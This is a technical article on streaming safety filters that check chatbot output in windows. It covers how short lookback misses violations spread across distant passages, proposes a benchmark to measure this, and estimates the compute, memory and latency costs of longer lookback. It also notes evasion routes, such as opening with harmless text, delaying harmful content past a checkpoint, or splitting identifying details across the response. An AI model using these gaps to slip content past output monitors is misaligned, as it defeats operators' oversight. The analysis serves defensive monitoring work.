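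A response can violate a policy by leaving out a required statement. On medical, legal and financial questions, OpenAI wants the model to include a "concise disclaimer" that it is not a professional, or a recommendation to consult one. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has a similar rule for expert advice, which the AI Alliance summarizes as "Such responses must contain appropriate disclaimers." OpenAI also requires the model to indicate "in each model response" when it omits something because of local law.

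A filter can't determine from one window that a response lacks a required statement, because the statement may be in another window. Suppose a response gives 1,200 tokens of advice on back pain and recommends seeing a doctor in the last sentence. A filter that flagged every window without that recommendation would flag this response several times. It should flag a response only if all the windows lack the recommendation, which reverses the any-window rule. One bit is enough to record whether the statement has appeared, and a second can record whether the response gives advice. The filter also has to detect the end of the response, because even if a window covers everything written so far, the model may still add the statement.

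**Balance across a text.** The Model Spec lists "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a way a model could steer a user. On topics with several perspectives, it says the model should "allocate attention proportionately", according to how widely accepted and well supported each perspective is. In one example, a user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should rise, and the recommended answer has one paragraph on the benefits, one on the drawbacks and a closing sentence.

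If each of those paragraphs were 600 tokens long, a 250-token window would usually contain arguments for one side only, and a classifier that flagged one-sided windows would flag a balanced answer. To measure the proportions, the filter needs a running count of the tokens devoted to each viewpoint. These counts don't cover everything OpenAI asks for, because the model should also give the strongest arguments for each side, and a long paragraph can contain weak ones. The filter also needs the user's query, because OpenAI lets users ask for a one-sided argument.

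**Contradiction between distant passages.** A travel guide says on its first page that the toy museum is closed on Mondays, but 3,000 tokens later its suggested itinerary sends the reader there on a Monday. At least one of the passages is misleading, though each is fine by itself. Detecting this kind of violation can require far more memory than detecting the others. Suppose the guide lists which of 30 museums open on Mondays, then recommends one of the 30 for a Monday visit. There are $2^{30}$ possible lists, so if the filter stores fewer than 30 bits about the list, at least two different lists leave it with the same stored information. If the guide recommends a museum on which those two lists disagree, it contradicts one list and agrees with the other, but the filter gives the same verdict in both cases and is therefore wrong in one of them.

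The filter therefore needs at least one bit for every fact that a later passage might contradict. A developer could list these facts for a guide with a fixed format, but in ordinary prose almost any statement could be one of them, so it is safest to store the text itself.

The meaning of some passages depends on context elsewhere in the response. Suppose a user asks for a short story about a fraudulent doctor. The response introduces him as a swindler at token 30, and at token 700 he tells a patient to throw away her pills and drink his tonic. A 250-token window around the speech contains confident, dangerous medical advice but not the sentence that shows it is fiction, so a classifier that flags the window raises a false alarm.

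A second response introduces the speaker at token 30 as an experienced pharmacist with useful tips for the reader and has the same speech at token 700, so it does give dangerous advice. The classifier reads identical text around token 700 in both responses, so it must either flag the story or miss the violation. A classifier that labels each window at face value mainly misses violations under the other kinds of policy, but with frames it also flags harmless responses.

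OpenAI's rules on extremist content depend on frames in this way. The Model Spec contains two sample answers with the same propaganda quotation. OpenAI accepts the answer that identifies the quotation as propaganda and explains why it is harmful. It rejects the other, which adds only where the quotation came from, because that answer reproduces propaganda "without context or critical framing". Both samples fit into a single window, but in a long historical essay the explanation could be several pages from the quotation.

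Not every frame makes a passage acceptable. In another sample, the model writes that it doesn't endorse extremist views and then produces a recruitment pamphlet, which OpenAI rejects "even with a disclaimer". The filter therefore has to store the current frame and apply rules for which frames make which content acceptable. If the policy distinguishes four frames, such as plain statement, fiction, quotation and example of a mistake, two bits are enough to store the current one. But frames can be nested, as when a character in a story reads out a newspaper article that quotes a politician. The filter then has to store every open frame in order and detect when each one ends.

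The table summarizes these requirements, and its last column shows when a filter can be certain of a breach.

| Kind of policy | What the filter must remember | When a breach is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Local ban | nothing beyond the window | when the forbidden stretch is complete |
| Combination of $m$ listed details | $m$ bits for each person described | when the last detail appears |
| Running total | a counter | when the total passes the limit |
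| Required statement | one bit | at the end of the response |
| Balance | a counter for each viewpoint | at the end of the response |
| Contradiction | possibly the whole text | when the second passage appears, unless a later correction counts |
| Dependence on a frame | the current frame and any frames around it | when the passage appears, unless a later explanation counts |

For most of these policies, the memory is tiny compared with the text. Filling it correctly is harder, because the classifier has to recognize a detail, a viewpoint or the start of a story in each window, and any mistake stays in memory. If it wrongly records that Marta's street has appeared, the bit stays at 1 for the rest of the response, and a harmless mention of her name 2,000 tokens later can trigger the alarm.

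Leaving exceptions out of a policy can reduce the memory a filter needs to enforce it. OpenAI makes no exception for historical or informational questions when it prohibits detailed instructions on dangerous activities, so a filter can ignore whether a request is framed that way. The filter may still need to look across passages, because instructions can be detailed only in combination. OpenAI does allow gore in scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts, among others. That is fairer to historians and novelists, but a filter that enforces the rule has to know the context of every passage.

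### Missing past and missing future

With a short window, the classifier lacks some of the text that the model has already written, which a longer lookback or a suitable memory can supply. During streaming, it also lacks the text that the model hasn't written yet, and no amount of lookback can supply that.

Research on computer security has drawn a similar boundary. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider identified which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. Basin et al. (2012) summarize his result as two rough conditions. The program's sequence of actions must be enough to decide whether it complies with the policy, and if a sequence complies, nothing bad may have happened at any earlier point in it. Such policies are called safety properties, a technical term unrelated to whether content is harmful. Basin et al. give the example of history-based access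 control, where a system grants or refuses a request based on earlier events. A filter that holds back each chunk and can only release it or end the stream is in much the same position as the monitors Schneider studied.

For a chatbot, the first condition means the response alone must show whether it breaches the policy. Some rules about fairness don't meet this condition. In an example from the Model Spec, a user submits the same proof twice, first under the name Mike and then under the name Maria. The model gives Mike 5 out of 5 and Maria 4.5. Nothing in the second response is wrong by itself, so even a full-response check would miss the breach unless it also read the earlier turns.

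The second condition means that every prefix of a permitted response must itself be permitted. The rule about Marta satisfies it, because if a whole response doesn't give all her details, no prefix of it does. A limit on copied words satisfies it too. For such policies, a filter that stores enough information about the earlier text can release a response until the next chunk would complete a violation, then withhold that chunk, as Frost's filter does. After Marta's name and hospital have appeared, it doesn't need to predict whether her street will follow.

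Required statements don't satisfy the second condition. If the advice on back pain recommends a doctor only in its last sentence, the complete response is permitted, although every earlier prefix lacks the recommendation. A filter that required every prefix to comply would have to stop the response before that sentence. A filter that waits until the end can't take back what the user has read, but it can append the missing recommendation if the provider lets it add text. This repair works for few other policies. It can't make Marta anonymous again, for example, though an added paragraph might restore the balance of an answer about taxes.

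The hardest decisions arise when later text may show that an apparent violation isn't one. Suppose that two responses have the same first 700 tokens, which end with the fraudulent doctor's speech but don't yet say who he is. One response then reveals that he is a swindler and that the patient recovered only because she ignored him. The other ends by recommending the tonic. A classifier that reads the whole prefix receives the same input in both cases at token 700, so its verdict must be wrong for one of them. The argument is the same as for the four choir histories, except that here the deciding text comes after the classifier's decision.

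The classifier can estimate which continuation is more likely, but either decision will still be wrong for some responses. Suppose 90 of 100 responses with such a beginning later include the explanation. Blocking them all at token 700 wrongly stops those 90, while releasing them all lets users read dangerous advice in the other 10. Blocking is then better only if the operator considers one exposure more than nine times as bad as one interrupted response.

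The filter can also hold the speech back while it waits for an explanation. At 50 tokens per second, an explanation that comes 100 tokens later means a two-second delay for the user. If no explanation comes, the filter has to hold the text until the response ends or the delay reaches the longest the operator will accept.

The policy must specify whether a late explanation counts, because waiting makes sense only if it does. If the policy applies to what the user has read at any given moment, the speech is a violation as soon as it appears on the screen, regardless of what follows. A policy can also require the explanation to come first. In OpenAI's accepted answer about propaganda, the model says that the quotation is for educational purposes before giving it. The context the filter needs then comes before the quotation, but a window that is too short can still leave it out.

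## How to measure what a window misses

The proofs show that a short window must miss some violations or raise false alarms, but not how often this happens in practice. A provider could try to measure this by running the same filter on a safety benchmark with a short lookback and then a long one. The two scores would probably be close, because most violations in the usual test sets are complete within a sentence or two.

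### Where the harm begins in existing data

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes the output guard that Astroware AI built to accompany HaloGuard 1.0. Its developers recorded the onset of harm in nearly every unsafe response in their training data. Of the 144,721 unsafe responses in their first corpus, only 3,122 (2.2%) had any safe text before the harm, and the rest were harmful from the first token. The developers consider this natural for such data, because the harmful examples come from models with weakened safety training, which tend to start answering immediately. For a second corpus, they deliberately wrote responses that open with a caveat, a refusal or a general overview, and 51.2% of the unsafe responses in it have a late onset.

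The Qwen3Guard timing test shows a similar pattern. According to Kavumba and colleagues, the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of its examples. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, annotators marked the earliest sentence in which a response becomes unsafe, and the Qwen Team removed samples with inconsistent annotations. That left 813 ordinary responses and 569 that include the model's reasoning. In the choir history, one annotator might mark the sentence about Mill Lane, another the sentence that introduces Marta, and a third nothing. The team would then have removed the example. This procedure is sensible for measuring how fast a filter reacts, but it tends to discard responses that require a long lookback.

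To test lookback, a test set must record the distance between the first and last passages the classifier needs, as well as the onset, the point where the response becomes unsafe. Suppose one response contains a forbidden insult at token 950, and another gives Marta's name at token 50 and her street at token 950. Both become unsafe at token 950, so the onset alone doesn't distinguish them. But a classifier can recognize the insult from a few words, while it needs about 900 tokens of lookback to connect the street to Marta.

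### Why 30% of a response is often enough

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how much of a response a classifier must read. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, which produced 41,944 usable prompt-response pairs. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labelled each pair by whether the response complied with a malicious intent, and found 1,535 harmful pairs (3.66%). Two people also labelled 1,050 of the pairs, and Gemini and both people gave the same label for about 90% of them.

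The researchers then trained five classifiers on complete responses. Two were the guard models Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two were smaller models built to detect attacks in prompts, and one was a decision model called LAYA. At test time, each classifier received the prompt and a growing share of the response, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%.

The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A classifier gives each response a score, and each threshold on that score yields a precision and a recall. The curve plots these values across all thresholds, and the area under it summarizes them in one number. A perfect classifier reaches 1, while random scores would reach about 0.036 here, the share of harmful pairs in the test set.

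With the first 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-response AUPRC. The AUPRC of Llama Guard, the best of the five, rose from 0.05 with the prompt alone to about 0.78 at 30% and 0.885 at 100%. The other four depended much less on the response, reaching 55–72% of their final AUPRC with the prompt alone.

This is good evidence that a filter can detect common harms early. Models usually refuse in the first sentence, and when they comply, they often begin with the instructions. Mishra and colleagues also cite Li and colleagues' streaming monitor, which was trained on partial responses and reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of at least 0.95 after about 18% of the tokens. Both results are encouraging for a provider that wants to stop a dangerous recipe before the user has read most of it.

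The prefix experiment provides little evidence about whole-response violations, though, because every prefix starts at the first token. A classifier that has read 30% of a response has full lookback over that part and lacks only the text that comes later. A fixed window also withholds earlier text. To measure the effect of that, researchers would have to hide the beginning of the response and show the end.

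The labels are another obstacle, because a response that complies with a malicious request usually contains passages that are harmful by themselves, and the choir history involves no malicious request. Even if the data included a few whole-response violations, they would hardly affect the result. If five of the test set's 249 or so harmful pairs depended on distant passages and a classifier missed all five, its recall would fall by two percentage points. That drop is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for Llama Guard's AUPRC runs from 0.84 to 0.93.

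Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they tested classifiers at fixed points and didn't run a complete filter that decides whether to stop, so they don't report how many safe responses such a filter would block. They also note that an attacker could open with harmless text or delay the harmful part until a checkpoint has passed.

How much an early prefix reveals depends on the setting. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) describes a related test in which a classifier sees an AI agent's first few actions and has to predict whether the agent will break a policy. For nearly all the models tested, performance fell as the prefix included more actions. According to the paper, this is because the longer prefixes still end before the violation, so the classifier has to forecast it from ambiguous evidence. A correct verdict on a prefix can therefore be a good guess about the rest,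 which is useful for stopping a response early but doesn't show that the classifier can connect two passages.

### A guard model that judged the prompt

A classifier can also score well without reading much of the response. If harmful prompts usually receive harmful responses in the test data, the prompt alone is a good predictor. HaloGuard 2.0's developers checked for this with 332 matched pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, one that turns harmful partway through and one that stays safe to the end. The classifier handles a pair correctly if it flags the harmful response and passes the safe one.

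The version trained only on the first corpus handled 13.9% of the pairs correctly. It flagged both responses in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%. Its unsafe recall was therefore about 60%, and its false positive rate was 45.8%. Without the safe twins, only the recall could have been measured, and the result might have looked mediocre but usable. On the harmful responses, the median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harmful content began.

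The classifier never flagged only the safe twin. Lenin and colleagues put particular weight on this because they think a guard model that read the responses would sometimes get a pair backwards. This seems less telling than they suggest, because a classifier that used the response only a little, and always in the right direction, would never get a pair backwards either. The identical verdicts for both twins in 86% of pairs and the alarms that came too early are stronger evidence.

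The same version did very well on one public benchmark. On HarmBench, where half of the responses are unsafe, its F1 was 91.6%, while the best guard model from another developer in the comparison reached 88.2%. On XSTest-Response, which consists mostly of safe answers to prompts that sound dangerous, it scored only 68.0%, far below WildGuard's 94.7%. A provider that had looked only at HarmBench could have chosen a classifier that mostly judged the prompt. (The developers picked the decision thresholds on the benchmarks themselves, which may flatter their scores slightly.)

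The developers' attempts to fix the problem are also useful to test designers. In an early set of additional training data, one language model wrote the safe twins and another wrote the unsafe ones. Training on this data raised the share of correctly handled pairs from 13.9% to 88%, but the average F1 on six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The developers attribute part of this gap to the two models' writing styles, which let the classifier tell the twins apart without judging their content. They later had the same model write both.

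A benchmark average can favour a classifier that is worse at detecting harm that begins mid-response. In one round of development, Lenin and colleagues compared a corrected model with a mixture of the corrected and original models. The corrected model had higher onset recall, which reflects how well a classifier detects such harm (72.6% against 47.6%), but lower average F1 (76.3% against 81.0%). The developers released a mixture of this kind and advise providers who care more about catching harm early to consider a model closer to the corrected one.

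Matched pairs show whether a classifier reads the response, but these pairs don't show how much lookback it needs. A 250-token window around the harmful passage in the harmful member of each pair may be enough to recognize it.

### A test that isolates lookback

Some test sets use long texts. *AprielGuard* (2025), a report on another guard model, describes one built from long conversations, incident summaries and similar documents, with policy-violating statements, manipulative reasoning or hidden instructions inserted at different depths. Chen and colleagues use two sets of long responses, with 1,059 and 1,866 samples, and SafetyNIAH, their own benchmark of harmful content in long contexts. Such tests can show whether a classifier finds a violation in a long text. But if the inserted statement breaks the policy by itself, a sliding window with enough overlap could also find it, perhaps more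 easily than a classifier that reads the whole text.

No public dataset appears to contain responses that deliberately spread the evidence for a violation over distant passages, along with permitted versions that contain each part alone. None of the benchmarks discussed here includes such responses, though a small or recent dataset may exist. The four versions of the choir history suggest how to build one.

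Each test group consists of four versions of a response: one with both details, one with only the name, one with only the street, and one with neither. All four answer the same prompt, so that the prompt can't reveal the verdict, and the same language model should write them all. People then need to read the complete responses and confirm that the name and street together identify someone and that neither does alone.

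The classifier has to apply the policy being tested. A guard model with fixed categories may flag every private person's name, and the test would then measure a difference between policies. Lenin and colleagues mention three guard models that accept a policy written by the operator: GPT-OSS-Safeguard, Nemotron-3.5-Safety and Shieldstral. The tester must use the same classifier and threshold throughout, so that only the amount of text the classifier receives changes.

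The tester then varies the distance between the two details, for example from 20 to 1,600 tokens, while keeping every response 2,000 tokens long. Longer responses would go through more checks, creating more chances of a false alarm, and their length alone might make the classifier perform worse. The tester should also vary where the pair appears in the response, so that the details don't always fall on the same side of a chunk boundary. The shortest distance is the baseline. If the filter misses violations at that distance, the cause is the classifier, because even a small window contains both details.

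Finally, the tester varies the lookback by changing the number of tokens carried over and keeps the chunk size at 200, so every run has ten checks. In the last run, the filter carries over the entire prefix, so its tenth check is also a full-response check. Comparing a windowed filter only with a single check at the end would be less informative, because the windowed filter has ten chances of a false alarm instead of one.

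In an invented example, there are 100 groups, and the two details are 400 tokens apart. A classifier whose window covers both details flags 90% of the forbidden versions. It also wrongly flags the name alone in three groups and the street alone in three others.

| Tokens carried over | Groups in which some window contains both details | Forbidden versions flagged (of 100) | Single-detail versions flagged (of 200) | Groups with all four verdicts correct |
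|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 200 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 300 | 50 | 48 | 6 | 42 |
| 400 | 100 | 90 | 6 | 84 |
| Entire prefix | 100 | 85 | 10 | 75 |

With 50 or 200 tokens carried over, the filter catches six forbidden versions, but only because it also flags the name or the street in a permitted version of the same group. With 300, the details share a window in half of the alignments, as the reach formula predicts, and with 400 they always do. In the last row, the classifier reads far more text than it needs and makes a few more mistakes. This can happen in practice, so the tester shouldn't treat the run with the longest lookback as perfect.

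Recall alone would be misleading, because a filter that flags every private person's name catches all the forbidden versions with any lookback. It also wrongly flags the single-detail versions, so it gets no group entirely right. The test should therefore plot both unsafe recall and the false positive rate on the single-detail versions against the lookback, with a separate pair of curves for each distance.

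The formula also predicts how recall changes with the number of tokens the filter carries over. With chunks of $c$ tokens and details $d$ tokens apart, recall should stay near its lowest level until the filter carries over $d-c$ tokens, rise in a straight line until it carries over $d$, and then level off. In the example, recall starts rising at 200 tokens and levels off at 400.

Departures from this shape help identify the cause of an error. If the filter gets whole groups right before any window can contain both details, the four versions probably differ in some other way, such as a second mention of the street that the tester overlooked. If recall stays low after every window that matters contains both details, a longer lookback won't help, because the classifier already receives both details and fails to combine them. A miss counts as a lookback error only if the classifier flags the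 same response with a longer lookback.

A hundred groups are enough to find a large effect. The margin of error for the 48% in the table would be about ten percentage points either way, and four times as many groups would halve it. The labels are also less noisy than those in ordinary benchmarks, because they follow from how the responses were built. When HaloGuard 2.0's developers examined 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of their model, they attributed 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to differences in policy, with some overlap.

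### Counting what doesn't fit

The proposed test measures what a filter can detect, but not how often users receive responses of this kind. To find that out, an operator has to look at real responses, and measuring their lengths is a good start.

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) made such a count for research on software security. They reviewed 72 papers that use language models, 15 of them on detecting vulnerabilities in code. Eight of those 15 used at least one model that reads no more than 512 tokens at a time. Evertz and colleagues counted the tokens in every function labelled as vulnerable in three collections of code samples, and worked out how many of these functions exceed common context sizes.

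| Length of vulnerable function | Devign | DiverseVul | PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any length | 12,460 | 18,945 | 6,004 |
| Over 512 tokens | 5,196 (41.7%) | 9,814 (51.8%) | 3,897 (64.9%) |
| Over 1,024 tokens | 2,642 (21.2%) | 5,835 (30.8%) | 2,594 (43.2%) |
| Over 2,048 tokens | 984 (7.9%) | 2,747 (14.5%) | 1,357 (22.6%) |

About half of these functions are too long for a 512-token model, so it classifies them with part of the code cut off. In one known vulnerability, the line that causes the error comes after the first 512 tokens, so it is missing from the model's input.

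The count doesn't show how many vulnerabilities a model would miss, because a function of 3,000 tokens may have its flaw in the first ten lines. On the other hand, Evertz and colleagues point out that detection often depends on code outside the function, so a model may lack necessary context even when it reads all of a short function.

A moderation team could repeat this audit in an afternoon with only a tokenizer and a sample of responses. With NeMo's default settings, the first check covers a response of up to 200 tokens, so the team would count the longer ones. If a customer service chatbot exceeds 200 tokens in 2% of its responses, a short lookback can affect only that 2%. A user trying to evade the filter can still ask for a long answer, unless the operator limits the length. If a writing assistant exceeds 200 tokens in 80% of its responses, the team has reason to investigate further.

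The next step is to measure how far apart the evidence is in confirmed violations. A reviewer marks the first and last passages needed to establish each violation, and the team counts the tokens from the start of the first to the end of the last. Suppose a team has 200 confirmed violations. The distance is at most 50 tokens in 150 of them, 150 tokens in 30, and more than 250 tokens in 20. NeMo's default window always contains all the evidence for the first group, contains it for the second in half of the possible alignments of window and text, and never contains it for the third. On average, that makes 165 of 200 violations, or 82.5%. A classifier that judged every window correctly would catch no more than that, unless it also flagged passages that the policy permits.

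Breaches of the rules on required statements and balance need a different annotation, because no two passages establish them. For these, a team could show a second reviewer only the text that the filter reads in one check and ask for a verdict. If reviewers can reach the right verdict from the complete response but not from any single window, the case is a whole-response violation for that filter.

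The measurement depends heavily on where the confirmed violations come from. If the team collects them from the filter's own alarms, nearly all of them will fit into a window, because the filter is unlikely to have caught the others. User complaints are less biased in this respect, but users are unlikely to complain about violations they asked for. The most reliable source is a random sample of complete responses, reviewed from beginning to end. This requires a lot of reading when violations are rare. At one violation per 1,000 responses, reviewers would have to read 10,000 responses to find about ten. The team can find more violations with the same amount of reading by drawing more of the sample from long responses, provided it corrects for this when estimating how common such violations are overall.

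## What a longer lookback costs in computation and delay

In the invented audit, NeMo's default window misses more than a sixth of the confirmed violations. The obvious remedy is to carry over more text, and the usual objection is that this makes the filter slower. That can mean that the classifier processes more tokens per response, that one machine can check fewer responses at once, that the first visible token appears later, or that more text is already on the screen when the filter catches a violation. A longer lookback can more than quadruple the number of tokens processed per response without delaying the first visible token.

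### Tokens processed per response

A filter that checks a 2,000-token response every 200 tokens makes ten checks. Assume it doesn't read the prompt. If each check after the first also rereads the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, the first check reads 200 tokens and the other nine read 250 each, for a total of 2,450. If the filter rereads the whole prefix at every check, it reads 200 tokens, then 400, up to 2,000, for a total of 11,000. If it stores its intermediate results in an attention cache, it reads each token once, for a total of 2,000.

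For a response of $N$ tokens, $n$ checks of equal chunks and $k$ tokens carried over, the totals are

$$\text{window: } N+(n-1)k \qquad \text{rereading: } \frac{N(n+1)}{2} \qquad \text{cache: } N.$$

With a fixed chunk size, the number of tokens a rereading filter processes grows roughly with the square of the response length. For a 4,000-token response, the rereading filter processes 42,000 tokens, while the fixed-window filter processes 4,950.

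Rereading takes even more computation when chunks are smaller. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a simulation in which the Qwen Team resubmitted the growing response to its full-response guard model after every 32 tokens. For a response of 2,048 tokens, this schedule requires 64 checks that process 66,560 tokens in total, over 32 times the length of the response. The streaming version reads each token once, and its processing time grew nearly in proportion to response length, while resubmission time grew much faster. The Qwen Team published only relative times, which show how processing time grows with length but not how many seconds a provider would save.

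ResponseGuard, a guard model described in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), also reprocesses the answer so far at the end of each sentence. It gives its verdict in a single pass, without writing out reasoning first. The paper calls the computation constant in the sense that a difficult case takes no more passes than an easy one, but each pass still takes longer on a longer text.

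This growth can be hard to see in tests on short responses. The average response in Yu and colleagues' latency test has 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks of about ten. Rereading the prefix at each chunk boundary means processing 1,360 tokens in total, or 8.5 times the length of the response. At the same chunk size, a 2,000-token response would need 200 checks and 201,000 processed tokens, or about 100 times its length.

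### The prompt changes the comparison

A guard model usually needs the user's prompt as well. If each check starts afresh, the guard model reads the prompt again every time. With a 500-token prompt, the totals become:

| Method | Response only | With a 500-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens carried over | 2,450 | 7,450 |
| Whole prefix reread | 11,000 | 16,000 |
| Whole prefix cached | 2,000 | 2,500 |
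| 50 tokens carried over, prompt cached | 2,450 | 2,950 |

Two thirds of the work in the first row is now rereading the prompt. The guard model with full lookback and a cache processes a third as many tokens as the short-window model. For a prompt of $q$ tokens, it processes $(n-1)(q+k)$ fewer, so the cache saves tokens whenever there is more than one check.

The guard model's own instructions, such as a list of forbidden categories, add to this computation in the same way as the prompt. They are the same for all users, so a server can cache the results of processing them and reuse those results for every response, but only if the instructions come first. If the required answer format comes after the response, the guard model has to process that format again at each check.

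Processing the input also takes most of the guard's time in *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a defence framework for AI agents. The guard outputs a single token, "allow" or "block", so generation takes almost no time. It reuses cached prefixes and limits the input to 4,096 tokens.

### What the cache costs in memory

For each token, every layer of a language model computes vectors called keys and values. When the model reads a later token, it compares that token with the keys of earlier tokens and uses the result to combine their values. In a model that reads strictly from left to right, later text can't change these keys and values, so the model can store them instead of computing them again.

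A token's stored keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. Suppose a windowed filter carries over tokens 151 to 200 and places them directly after the prompt. Their stored keys and values were computed with tokens 1 to 150 in context, so the filter can't reuse them once those tokens are gone. It has to process the 50 tokens again, although it can still reuse the cached prompt.

The memory per token is

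$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{dimension per head} \times \text{bytes per number}.$$

The cache stores a key and a value for each token in every key-value head of every layer, where a head is one of the parallel comparisons within a layer. With 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. A 2,000-token response therefore needs 250 MiB, while a 250-token window needs about 31 MiB. A 500-token prompt adds 62.5 MiB to each.

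A guard model with fewer parameters doesn't necessarily have a much smaller cache. One with 28 layers and the same key-value heads would still use 112 KiB per token, even if the rest of each layer had far fewer parameters. Storing each cached number in one byte instead of two halves the memory but loses some precision.

Longer lookback also adds a little computation, because the model compares each new token with all the stored ones. For a model of this shape with 8 billion parameters and 32 query heads, these comparisons add about 7% to the work for the 2,000th token, by a standard estimate. They equal the rest of the work only at around 30,000 tokens. The number of tokens processed is therefore a reasonable measure of computation for responses of ordinary length.

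### How many responses fit on one machine

Suppose a machine has 40 GiB left for caches after loading the guard model. It can hold the complete 2,000-token caches of 163 responses, or the 250-token caches of 1,310. This eightfold difference in capacity doesn't by itself justify short windows, because the machine also has to process the tokens, and a windowed filter that starts afresh at each check can delete its cache afterward.

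To include computation, assume the guard model reads 20,000 tokens per second when processing them in chunks, and each chatbot response grows by 50 tokens per second. A 2,000-token response then takes 40 seconds. Excluding the prompt, the windowed filter processes about 61 tokens per second for each response, so the machine can keep up with 326 responses at once. The cached filter needs less computation but runs out of memory at 163 responses.

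The 500-token prompt changes the order:

| Method | Limit from computation | Limit from memory | Responses checked at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens carried over | 107 | much higher | 107 |
| Whole prefix reread | 50 | much higher | 50 |
| Whole prefix cached | 320 | 131 | 131 |
| 50 tokens carried over, prompt cached | 271 | 655 | 271 |

These figures use invented speeds and assume the server reserves enough memory for every response to reach its full length. If responses are at different stages and the server allocates memory as they grow, the average cache covers 1,500 tokens including the prompt, and about 218 responses fit. A server that runs short of memory can also delete a cache and rebuild it later by rereading that response once.

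Stopping an unsafe response early saves some computation, but this hardly offsets what the checks use. On the five benchmarks that Yu and colleagues used, their filter saved between 64 and 451 tokens per unsafe response on average. If one response in 100 is unsafe, even the higher figure averages out to fewer than five tokens per response across all responses, safe and unsafe.

### Delay before the first token

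If the filter holds text back until a check is done, the user has to wait for the first chunk and the first check. The first check has no earlier response text to carry over, so the lookback setting can't affect it. With chunks of 200 tokens, the first text appears after about 4.4 seconds in the example, whether the filter later carries over 50 tokens or the whole prefix. (The model takes 0.4 seconds to start and about four more to fill the chunk.)

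The time the last check takes depends on lookback. A windowed filter that rereads the prompt processes 750 tokens in about 0.04 seconds, and a filter that rereads the whole prefix processes 2,500 tokens in about 0.13 seconds. The user would hardly notice the difference while waiting four seconds for each chunk.

Extra computation adds delay when a machine is so busy that checks have to queue. Before that point, delay grows little. In *Persona Guardrail*'s tests, the median time for a guard call rose only from 19 to 25 milliseconds between 5 and 50 calls per second, and 90% of calls finished within about 61 milliseconds. These times exclude the network and the rest of the application. An operator with spare capacity may therefore see no delay from a longer lookback until traffic increases.

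NVIDIA compared NeMo Guardrails with and without streaming by timing 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o with what it calls "a very basic timing script". The streaming runs used the default settings.

| Time to first token (presumably in seconds) | Streaming enabled | Streaming disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.55 | 3.68 |
| Median | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| Standard deviation | 0.12 | 1.69 |
| Minimum | 0.42 | 0.45 |
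| Maximum | 0.93 | 7.42 |

NVIDIA doesn't give the response lengths or name the guard model. If each column covers 20 requests, the margin of error for the slower mean is about ±0.8, so the gap is clearly real. The fastest request took almost the same time with and without streaming, perhaps because the response was very short.

The fast times also fit the description of the default mode in NVIDIA's blog post, where each token goes to the user immediately, better than the diagram in the configuration guide. If the user had to wait until the buffer held 200 tokens, as in the diagram, GPT-4o would have had to write more than 360 tokens per second to reach a mean of 0.55 seconds. But if tokens go out before any check, the measured delay doesn't include a check, and raising `context_size` from 50 to 2,000 shouldn't change it on a machine with spare capacity. To measure the delay that a longer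 lookback adds, a tester would have to set `stream_first` to false, vary `context_size` and time the later chunks as well as the first.

### Keeping pace with the generator

When a filter shows text before checking it, the user may read part of a violation. *Streaming vs Blocking*, OpenAI's guide to its toolkit of checks for developers, makes the same distinction as NVIDIA. By default, the toolkit waits for all checks before showing the response, while its streaming mode checks the prompt first and then shows the response immediately. How much unsafe text the user sees in streaming mode depends on how often the guard model runs and how long each check takes.

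Kavumba and colleagues measured this speed for StreamGuard, their family of guard models, which judge every token and read the whole prefix. They divide the guard model's average time per decision, $r$, by the generating model's average time per token, $\bar g$:

$$\rho = \frac{r}{\bar g}.$$

When the ratio is below 1, the verdict on a token is ready before the next token appears. The researchers ran the models on NVIDIA H100 processors. They started with a prefix of 1,024 tokens, timed the next 1,024, and averaged 100 runs. The 8B Llama 3 generator took 9.8 milliseconds per token on one processor, and the 70B Llama 3 generator took 99.2 milliseconds on two.

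| StreamGuard version | Time per decision | Ratio to the 8B generator | Ratio to the 70B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 0.3B | 2.4 ms | 0.243 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 3.2 ms | 0.330 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 3.7 ms | 0.375 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 4.3 ms | 0.439 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 4.9 ms | 0.501 | 0.050 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 6.0 ms | 0.616 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 9.5 ms | 0.969 | 0.096 |

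All the ratios are below 1, so on average every version keeps up with both generators, even with more than 1,000 tokens of lookback. The 8B guard model only narrowly keeps up with the 8B generator. Because the ratios use averages, individual decisions could still arrive late.

For guard models slower than the generator, Kavumba and colleagues estimate the additional tokens that reach the user as $\max(0, \lceil\rho\rceil-1)$, so a ratio of 1.5 would mean one extra token. The estimate is reasonable if the guard model catches up by reading several waiting tokens in one pass, which a cache allows. If a guard model with that ratio instead judged every token in turn, it would fall steadily further behind, and its verdict on token 450 would arrive only when the generator had written about 675 tokens.

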